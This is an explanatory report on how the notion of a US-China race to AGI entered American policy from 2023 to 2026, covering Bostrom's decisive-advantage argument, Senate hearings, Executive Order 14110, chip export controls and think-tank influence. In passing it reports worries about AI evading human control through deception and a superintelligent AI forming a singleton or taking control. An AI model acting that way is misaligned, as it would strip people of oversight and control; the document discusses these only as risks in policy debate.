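# How the idea of a race to AGI entered United States government policy, 2023 to 2026

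## What an AGI race is, and what counts as government adoption

An AGI race is a contest between states to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The states compete because they believe the winner will gain a large and lasting advantage. Until about 2023, mostly philosophers, AI researchers and readers of a few internet forums discussed the idea. By 2026, American officials, legislators and advisory bodies had used versions of it in hearings, commission reports and presidential directives, nearly always with China as the rival.

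Government documents describe the goal differently. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Its public text does not contain the words AGI, superintelligence or China. The commission wanted the country to reach a particular technology, while the president wants a lasting lead in AI generally. Whether the memorandum restates the commission's idea more cautiously or expresses a different idea that sounds similar depends on what people mean by a race.

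### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI vary more than the policy debate suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It defines superintelligence as AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything, which might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets lower thresholds for both terms. Its AGI can automate most of the tasks people perform, and its superintelligence surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain. The USCC defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains, but adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which the second paper would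 call superintelligence. People who agree that the United States must reach AGI first may therefore mean quite different systems.

The journalist Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that Washington should drop AGI as a target because it has built a strategy around something it can neither define nor measure. He notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Krikke has a point, since a government can't tell when it has won a race without a clear finish line. But the case for racing rests on a narrower capability, AI that can do AI research, which is much easier to observe and doesn't require a precise definition of AGI.

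### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in a 2014 book on superintelligence, and its central term, "decisive strategic advantage", is his. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The argument is that fast progress can widen a lead until it becomes lasting dominance.

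Fast progress comes from automating AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe a point at which AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI, so that human experts no longer limit the pace. Shortages of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) might slow progress, but AI could ease those too, for example by designing better chips.

The lead then grows as progress speeds up. By Grace's account, the leader in the historical technology races Bostrom looked at was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes less time than that, the leader finishes before the follower starts. A slower transition can still leave the follower far behind, because progress accelerates along the way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two projects each double their AI's ability every six months, and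 one is three months ahead. The leader's AI is then about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time drops to one month past some threshold, the leader will have doubled three times by the time the follower reaches it. The leader's AI will then be eight times as capable, though the lead is still three months. If both projects keep doubling monthly, the ratio stays at eight. It grows further only if progress keeps accelerating, and otherwise the leader has to use its lead while it has it.

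A state with a decisive advantage in AI might use it to stop others from catching up. Amadori and colleagues list the military tools that believers in this scenario expect: cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and large coordinated drone swarms. A state with these could shut down other countries' AI programmes by threat or by force. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already named the end state a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can block any threat to its own supremacy. The holder of a decisive advantage could decline to use it to form a singleton. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to form one.

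The competitors Bostrom described were projects, each of which might be a laboratory, a company or conceivably a handful of people. People in Washington who talk about a race treat countries as the competitors. Grace points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties would control different copies of it. Several American companies competing with one another resemble that situation more than they resemble a national team.

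On another point, the swap makes the argument stronger. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed an objection to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still gets less research done than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This objection is much weaker for the United States than for a start-up, because the United States has about a quarter of the world's output and would need only a threefold jump to match all other countries combined. Christiano also acknowledged that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition.

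Other objections apply to states directly. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike even by a superintelligence, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Krikke adds that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, spread across borders and rewarded the countries that applied them well. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because electricity could not do research to improve itself, as AGI might. These writers have shown that a lasting lead would require several conditions to favor the leader at once, but not that it is impossible.

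Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first to build superintelligence will dominate, and they point out that it assumes the builders can control the system. People who expect the builders to lose control accept much the same forecast of fast progress but conclude that nobody wins. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) worried about racing. If a developer needs six more months to install and test safety controls after the rest of the system works, taking that time in a close race may mean losing the lead to someone less careful. So may using a safety method that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. Bostrom also noted that a frontrunner with a comfortable lead would have the slack to be careful. The same reasoning can therefore persuade one reader to oppose the race and another to want their own side far ahead.

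### Three claims that travel together

Talk of "the AI race" usually bundles three claims:

- The United States competes with China in AI.
- The two countries are racing to AGI.
- Whoever reaches AGI first dominates for good.

Hardly anyone disputes that American and Chinese firms and armed forces are rivals, including people who do not share the alarm of the USCC, which describes heavy Chinese subsidies meant to achieve dominance in sectors that include AI, chips and robotics. A mutual race to AGI is much more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues, writing in the autumn of 2026, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The claim that AGI would bring permanent dominance is a forecast about a technology, and it could be true even if only one country were pursuing AGI.

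People can hold these claims in almost any combination. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence might well give one state a decisive advantage, and for that reason they want Washington to avoid provoking a race. An official who thinks AGI is hype can still want chip export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because ordinary weapons also use chips. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, fits all three claims but commits him to very little.

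Winning can also mean gaining market share, so that the world runs on a country's chips, models and software. This contest has no set end point, unlike a race to AGI, which whoever first builds a system past some threshold wins.

### A test for the framing

A text frames AGI as a race if it describes four things: a threshold (AGI, superintelligence or something equivalent), a rival, a reward for being first, and a lead that lasts. A text with only some of these is a partial case, and it matters which are missing.

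The opening passage of *The Free World Must Prevail* narrowly meets all four criteria. The essay is from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It begins, "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," which identifies both the threshold and the reward. The passage names China as a rival still in contention. It is least explicit about the lasting lead. Aschenbrenner asks whether the free world can keep its "preeminence", which could be temporary, but he also writes that the free world's "very survival" is at stake in the race to AGI, and a side that does not survive cannot try again.

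The full title of President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, begins with "Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" and goes on to national security objectives and to safety, security and trustworthiness, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The title mentions no threshold, rival or prize. A country can lead in AI year by year, as it can in aviation, and can lose the lead and regain it. A title is a small sample of a long document, but searching the rest for strong words would be a poor way to learn more. The official text on GovInfo, the federal government's document site, contains the phrase "decisive edge", but the phrase describes what American security institutions once sought from radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion.

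Neither of the two texts that call for the most fully meets the criteria. The USCC's recommendation includes the threshold and the word "racing", but it names no rival and does not mention a lasting lead. Readers can infer that the rival is China, since the commission exists to study it, but they cannot infer that the lead would last. NSPM-11 refers to an enduring advantage and unnamed adversaries, but it lacks the threshold. It also provides for a classified annex, so any verdict on it covers only the public text.

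### Five levels of adoption

The test identifies what kind of idea a text contains. This report separately grades the government's commitment to that idea on five levels.

| Level | What counts | What it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | An official or legislator makes the argument in a hearing, interview or post | Nothing |
| Advice | A commission or advisory body recommends acting on it | Nothing, until someone with power agrees |
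| Executive directive | The president signs an order or memorandum built on it | Federal agencies, until a president rescinds it |
| Statute | Congress writes it into law | Whoever the law covers, until Congress changes it |
| Public money | The government spends on a programme because of it | The sums spent |

This report assigns each text to the level of the body that issued it, regardless of what the text asks for. The USCC's report therefore counts as advice, even though it called for multiyear contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies. Directives carry more force but are easy to undo. NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces NSM-25, which had lasted about nineteen months, in a single sentence. NSPM-11's orders to agencies also remain "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they depend on Congress for funding.

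Money is the hardest level to interpret because governments pay for data centres and power lines for many reasons, including jobs. A large budget does not show that a government has adopted the idea of an AGI race unless the race is a stated reason for the law or programme behind it.

### The rivalry before 2023

US officials worried about Chinese AI well before they talked about AGI. In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. These headline goals were about rank and industrial output, but American readers took them as a challenge. That November Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted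 that China would catch up by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030. Congress set up a national commission on AI in 2018, which reported in 2021, and in February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The language became stronger under President Biden. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, and that its earlier aim of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, saying that they helped the country build supercomputers and modern weapons.

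## 2023: extinction warnings reach Congress and the White House

The Commerce Department did not cite AGI as a reason for its 2022 chip restrictions. Scientists and company heads made AGI a subject for Congress in spring 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. They mostly described AGI as a danger.

### Two public warnings

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) called the letter a response to GPT-4. The signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily.

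On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, also signed. The statement named no country and proposed no policy, which made it easier to sign than the letter.

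### The May hearing

Altman testified on 16 May, between the two warnings, to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how unfamiliar the subject still was. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that he feared his industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

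Marcus also introduced the term AGI, mainly to say it was not close and might take fifty years. Altman used it to argue for regulation. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he replied that existing models did not need one but that systems approaching AGI would. Hirono agreed and linked AGI to "major harms". She was the only senator to use the term that day. Her colleagues asked mostly about elections, copyright, privacy and children.

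The senators raised the subject of China. Hawley mentioned it first, in his opening statement, as one of the places where people were developing AI. Lindsey Graham told Altman that no world organisation would get regulation right without doing something about China, and Chris Coons was concerned that Chinese AI was required to reinforce Communist Party values. None of them connected China with AGI, and the case against China did not depend on it. In June the journalist Geoffrey Cain made that case to another Judiciary subcommittee on the grounds of surveillance and human rights, in testimony titled *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism* (Cain, 2023).

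When Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new AI agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He still wanted the agency, and proposed licensing only the most powerful systems while sparing start-ups and open-source developers. This protects small firms, but it does not really address the risk of slowing American industry, since the companies he wanted to license were the ones keeping America ahead. He also argued that American power over the chip supply and over AI companies would let the United States set standards that other countries had to follow.

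Marcus had signed the pause letter, but he accepted that a pause was unrealistic after Blumenthal warned that "adversaries" were moving ahead and Cory Booker said that nobody was going to pause. Marcus distinguished research, which he said the country needed "to keep pace with our foreign rivals", from releasing a product to 100 million people without outside review. A government could restrict such releases without slowing research, at least while the danger came from public use and not from training the system.

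Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The May hearing fits that account poorly, because Graham and Altman both talked about China and both wanted an agency that could revoke a company's licence.

### The July hearing

By 25 July Blumenthal had changed his emphasis. According to the transcript of the second hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he opened by talking about machines out of control and "potentially even human extinction". Later he said that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio, one of the three witnesses, was less sure and said a few years to a couple of decades. Blumenthal also cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as proof that the country could do big things, by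 which he meant controlling AI. Sixteen months later the USCC also invoked the Manhattan Project when it recommended racing to build AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, well over a hundred times the world's yearly output, and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He then cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect such machines to take control. Nine days later, in a submission to a federal advisory committee (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023), Bengio considered a value in the quadrillions plausible, but only if people also identified and reduced the risks.

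Of the witnesses, Amodei came closest to making a safety argument for staying ahead, though he did not use the term AGI. His main worry was that within two or three years AI might supply the missing knowledge for large biological attacks. His first request to Congress was to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. This would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" while keeping its lead. Bostrom had observed that a frontrunner with a comfortable lead can be careful, and Amodei was proposing to use trade policy to preserve such a lead for America. But export controls only delay competitors. Congress would have had to impose the standards separately, and Amodei also asked for mandatory testing.

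Hawley asked about the supply chain too, including whether to prohibit Chinese components, what an invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production, and whether the United States should hurry to decouple from China. Amodei said he knew little about components and was more concerned about where American technology ended up. But he agreed that moving chip production to the United States was "absolutely essential", and he complained that it might take five to seven years when some of the dangers were two or three years off. Hawley, who wanted to decouple from China anyway, and Amodei, who was worried about bioweapons, could therefore both support building chip factories in the United States.

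Russell questioned how far ahead China was likely to get. He had visited China a month earlier to talk to institutions working on AGI, and he thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said Chinese laboratories mostly built inferior copies of American systems, and that state security was the main customer of about 40 of 50 leading Chinese AI start-ups. He considered Britain the closest competitor in basic research. But he also said China did intend to lead the world and was probably spending more public money than the United States. If Russell was right, the United States had room for some delay in 2023, though his testimony could not establish how long that would remain true.

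Bengio did not want any one country to win the race to AGI. He proposed that several allied governments run secure laboratories to study defences against rogue AI, partly in case one of those governments stopped being democratic while it controlled a superhuman system. He also wanted to agree on basic safety measures with China, "as the first interlocutor". His approach was close to the opposite of having a democracy build AGI first and then decide what to do.

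Several people at the two hearings wanted the United States to lead in AI, but nobody proposed that it try to reach AGI before China, which is a stronger and much newer goal.

### Schumer's framework and the Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, had combined the two subjects in a speech on 21 June. His SAFE Innovation framework was named for security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability, and he called innovation its "North Star". He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI, but he did not describe a threshold that one side would cross first. He also announced a series of expert forums, with national security and "doomsday scenarios" among the planned topics.

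The Senate held nine of these Insight Forums behind closed doors between September and December. The last two, on risk and on national security, both took place on 6 December. Bengio spoke at the forum on risk. He began his submission, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), with the pace of progress, writing that in 2019 the most advanced model could not reliably count to ten. The guests at the security forum included Eric Schmidt, who had predicted in 2017 that China would catch up, and Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir.

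Schumer and three other senators published their conclusions in May 2024 and put AGI in the chapter on national security. They noted that experts disagreed about the definition, and asked Senate committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how large the risks would be, and then develop a policy. This made AGI a respectable subject for legislators, though the senators did not yet treat it as a goal.

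### Executive Order 14110

The White House was hearing similar warnings. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reported that President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". In July seven companies promised him they would test their models for safety, but the promises were voluntary. On 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.

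The order's strictest provision covered dual-use foundation models, which it defined as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. It gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, a worry that Blumenthal had likened to science fiction in July.

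Until the Commerce Department wrote a better test, companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25, so the line stood at roughly five times the compute of the best-known model of the day. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the line was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if they could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The two main figures fit together:

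10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a cluster at the limit would take three to five weeks to train a model at the limit. In May Altman had told senators that a limit based on compute would be the easiest to set, though he would have preferred to test for dangerous capabilities.

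Congress had passed no AI law that would let Biden demand this information, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. This choice tied AI safety to national defence in law and also limited what Biden could do. Companies had to disclose their training activities, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need a licence. The order set no safety limits and did not forbid a company to release a model that tested badly. O'Sullivan overstates the order in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* by writing that firms had to show that their models stayed within specified safety limits.

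By the four-part test, the order falls far short of describing an AGI race. It sets a numerical threshold, but companies that crossed it only had to file paperwork. It never names China, and it uses "adversaries" to mean people who might misuse AI, not competitors in a race. Biden wrote that rapid progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment" for the sake of security, the economy and society, but he didn't describe a special reward for being first or a lead that would last. On the scale of adoption, the order is an executive directive, and the idea it adopted was that advanced AI is dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

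Section 4.8 mattered more for what came later. It gave the president's national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to draft a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI and how to respond when adversaries used it against them. Biden signed the result, NSM-25, in October 2024. Six weeks before the order, O'Shaughnessy had warned that urgency about superintelligence would turn AI into a national security issue and move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council. Section 4.8 seems to fit that warning, although the Pentagon was already using AI and would have needed rules for it anyway.

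### Whether the warnings advertised AI

Critics suspected that the warnings helped to sell the technology. O'Sullivan points out that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and he argues that talk of catastrophe makes them look indispensable and justifies enormous investment. O'Shaughnessy complained more narrowly that Altman used hypothetical future systems at the May hearing to avoid hard questions about his current products. The transcript gives this some support, since Altman said that his licensing scheme was not for what models could do today. Even a senator who distrusted Russell's warning would have heard the figure of $14 quadrillion.

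But ChatGPT had already made AI widely known. Hawley told the May hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal opened with a speech that ChatGPT had written for him, and three other senators described experiments that they or their staff had done. Altman said he would love people to use his products less, because OpenAI was short of chips. This is good evidence that senators did not need a warning to notice AI, but weaker evidence about investors and governments, whom a company may want to impress even when it has more users than it can serve.

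ChatGPT also cannot explain everything that senators came to discuss. Their own experiments had led them to ask about fake polling places and imitation Garth Brooks songs, but they needed scientists to tell them that such chatbots might lead to a machine that could take over the world. O'Shaughnessy feared that this belief would push Washington towards harsher chip restrictions on China. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions in October 2023, a month after he wrote, but it was closing gaps in rules that it had justified a year earlier without citing superintelligence.

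## The think tanks, commissions and fellowships behind the argument

Several of the officials who designed the October 2022 chip restrictions had already argued for them at a national commission or a university think tank. Other outside organisations helped draft Executive Order 14110, placed people in congressional offices, or wrote reports under government contract. Many of these organisations received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that gives heavily to work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

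Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names several of these organisations as likely influences on how the Biden administration thought about a race to AGI. Transformer, which covers AI policy, discloses that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) is its primary funder and also supports the journalism centre where the article's author works. The article is hardly promotional, since it criticises the race narrative and includes its own funder among the likely influences. But the foundation has paid for much of this network and for some of the reporting on it.

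These organisations clearly had access to officials, who hired their people, met with them and asked them to testify. Their influence is harder to establish, because that requires showing that the government did something it would not have done without them.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created and funded the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which had 15 members and was chaired by Eric Schmidt. Its *Final Report*, delivered in March 2021, presents its advice as "a strategy for winning the AI era". The commissioners clearly identified China as the rival, but winning an "era" did not mean reaching a specific endpoint first. Their main recommendations concerned research money, recruitment, military use and chips, and did not depend on the idea of AGI. They called for $40 billion for AI research, which VentureBeat reported they considered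 a "modest down payment".

The commission tried to make its advice easy to adopt by supplying draft bills and executive orders along with its recommendations. Federal agencies lent it civilian and military staff, and members of Congress and their aides worked closely with it. The government still adopted only part of its advice. According to Transformer, the commission wanted Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The commission also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a lead of at least two generations over China in advanced chips, and the Biden administration eventually went further on both.

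The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work, and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, ran it. SCSP had access to the administration, and Jake Sullivan gave his speech of 16 September 2022, about keeping as large a lead as possible, at its summit. But SCSP cannot have originated the policy he described, because cabinet-level officials had approved the underlying strategy in the summer of 2021, before SCSP existed. This is according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's history of Biden's China policy (2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former officials. SCSP did not start publishing its main proposals on AGI until 2025.

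### CSET and the argument about chips

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, also served on Schmidt's commission. He had researched existential risk at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but CSET mostly studied more immediate subjects such as chips, skilled workers and military AI.

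CSET researchers including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan co-wrote reports that urged the United States and its allies to control the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They reasoned that training advanced AI takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies could make, using machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. If the three governments acted together, China could neither buy the best chips nor easily learn to make them. This argument did not depend on anyone ever building AGI. In September 2020, Matheny urged Congress to adopt joint controls on the equipment. In March 2021, Khan told senators that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips.

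In 2019 the first Trump administration barred companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese technology firm, with American technology without a licence. Many suppliers replied that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American equipment or know-how. Chris McGuire, who directed research at Schmidt's commission, told The Wire China (2025), "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain", and the Huawei case had shown that Washington had the legal tools to use it.

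### From research posts to the October 2022 controls

By 2021 Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan, Khan and McGuire had joined the Biden administration. Matheny became the president's deputy assistant for technology and national security, with a post split between the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Chhabra ran the NSC's technology team, which McGuire also joined, and Buchanan advised on technology at the White House. Former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls, partly because he united the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments in support of them.

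The team had instructions to work on equipment controls before Biden took office. Chhabra and McGuire led the search for chokepoints in the supply chain and for legal powers to use them. Their strategy was approved by the summer of 2021, and they had a first plan by the end of that year. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Two months later, the government used the foreign direct product rule against Russia.

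The China plan then took most of another year because the departments disagreed. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They preferred to keep China dependent on American technology, which would give the United States leverage in later negotiations over AI, and they warned that a ban would push Beijing to build its own chip industry. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned toward Treasury's view. The NSC team replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology, and research from CSET and the commission suggested that China would find the chipmaking equipment very hard to copy. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, lobbied against the plan, but Biden sided with the NSC.

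Nvidia was also about to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Acting became politically easier in August 2022, when China held large military exercises around Taiwan after the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited the island. On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and an older chip, the A100, to China. The full rule followed on 7 October. It covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them, used the foreign direct product rule to reach suppliers abroad, and required officials to refuse licences by default. Matheny had helped to shape the plan but left the White House to run RAND before the final decision.

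This is strong evidence that the researchers had influence. They had published their proposals beforehand, held the jobs that mattered, and won an argument they could have lost. But it's less clear that they changed the direction of policy. Trump's officials had already pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of its best chipmaking machines. The Pentagon was worried about China's armed forces, and Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. Without the CSET group, the United States would probably still have restricted Chinese chipmaking, though perhaps later and with narrower rules.

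Most of this history also comes from people who took part in it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warns that its interviewees may have exaggerated their own roles, and Chhabra, one of the few it quotes by name, was working for Anthropic when Carnegie's researchers interviewed him. However, the researchers also interviewed a senior Treasury official, and the dates would be the same even if interviewees exaggerated their roles.

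### How far AGI explains the controls

CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the official aims as denying China supercomputers, advanced chipmaking and certain chips with potential military uses. Several later writers say that AGI was also a reason, but the evidence for this is weaker than their wording suggests.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that Biden officials thought restrictions were essential to win "the race to artificial general intelligence". Most claims in that part of the report rest on interviews, but the endnote for this one cites none. It names an official summary of Biden's November 2022 meeting with Xi but links to an explainer on AGI from the consulting firm McKinsey. In an opinion article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write only that the goal of an AGI lead "reportedly" motivated the controls in part. Transformer states the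 connection more firmly, but it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two sources aren't independent. Transformer also reports that key officials grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came nearly two months after the chip rule.

Officials did describe a related motive to Carnegie's researchers. They said that AI's abilities grew exponentially with computing power, so small early restrictions would have large effects later. They also believed that AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology would all give outsized gains to the countries that developed them first. These beliefs meet every part of the four-part test for an AGI race except the threshold.

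The same reasoning explains why Sullivan gave up the goal of staying two generations ahead. Chips can work together, so a country can make up for worse ones by using more of them. If each generation doubles a chip's performance, 40,000 chips from two generations back can do the work of 10,000 new ones, though they cost more and use more electricity. Officials assumed that China would manage this. A fixed lead in chip quality would then not give a fixed lead in AI, so they decided to make the gap as wide as possible. Expecting AGI soon would have been a further reason to want this, but neither the arithmetic nor the military uses that worried the Pentagon depend on AGI.

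Interviews from 2025 are also questionable evidence of what people thought in 2022. Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI would bring "advantages that America should never surrender to China". By then, people in Washington had been talking about AGI for more than two years, and officials may have remembered their earlier reasons in those newer terms.

### RAND and Executive Order 14110

RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American armed forces since the 1940s, gets most of its money from the federal government. After Matheny took over in 2022, it also became a large recipient of Open Philanthropy's AI funding. In October 2023 the foundation gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at his discretion. The grant record, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), lists what he spent it on: a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate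 school, a new centre for China studies, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Including a grant in April, Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million that year.

RAND had no single position on AGI. In March 2024 it published a discussion in which its researchers disagreed about whether AI threatens human existence. Its clearest effect was on Executive Order 14110. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contained the reporting rule for large models and the instruction that led to NSM-25. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, responded that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). RAND also described its contribution as initial recommendations for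 some provisions, a smaller role than Politico described but still drafting advice.

Matheny went further, telling an internal meeting shortly before Biden signed the order that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. As head of RAND, he had some reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, but he spoke before the order became controversial, and Politico's reporting is consistent with his claim.

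In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny demanding documents. He argued that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made in testimony to the Senate six weeks before Biden signed it. The overlap is useful evidence, but it can't show who thought of the ideas first, and the White House was hearing similar ones from companies and scientists at the time. The rest of the letter is less reliable. Cruz treated the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close personal links to Anthropic, but its money comes from Moskovitz. Cruz also listed Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though Matheny had left the trust in December 2023.

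The $10.5 million gift is a weak explanation for the order, because the foundation gave the money in the same month that Biden signed. The April grant could have paid for some of the work, but RAND's drafts helped Washington monitor dangerous models and wouldn't have made it build AGI any faster. RAND's clearest contribution to the case for racing came later, in October 2024, when Dario Amodei wrote an essay crediting a RAND draft with the idea that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI first.

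### Horizon and the Politico investigation

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about emerging technology and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy is a major funder, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of these placements. According to Fortune (2023), it found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, who were helping to shape AI policy as part of a network that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared this would draw attention away from harm AI was already doing. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry putting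 its own staff into Congress to write laws.

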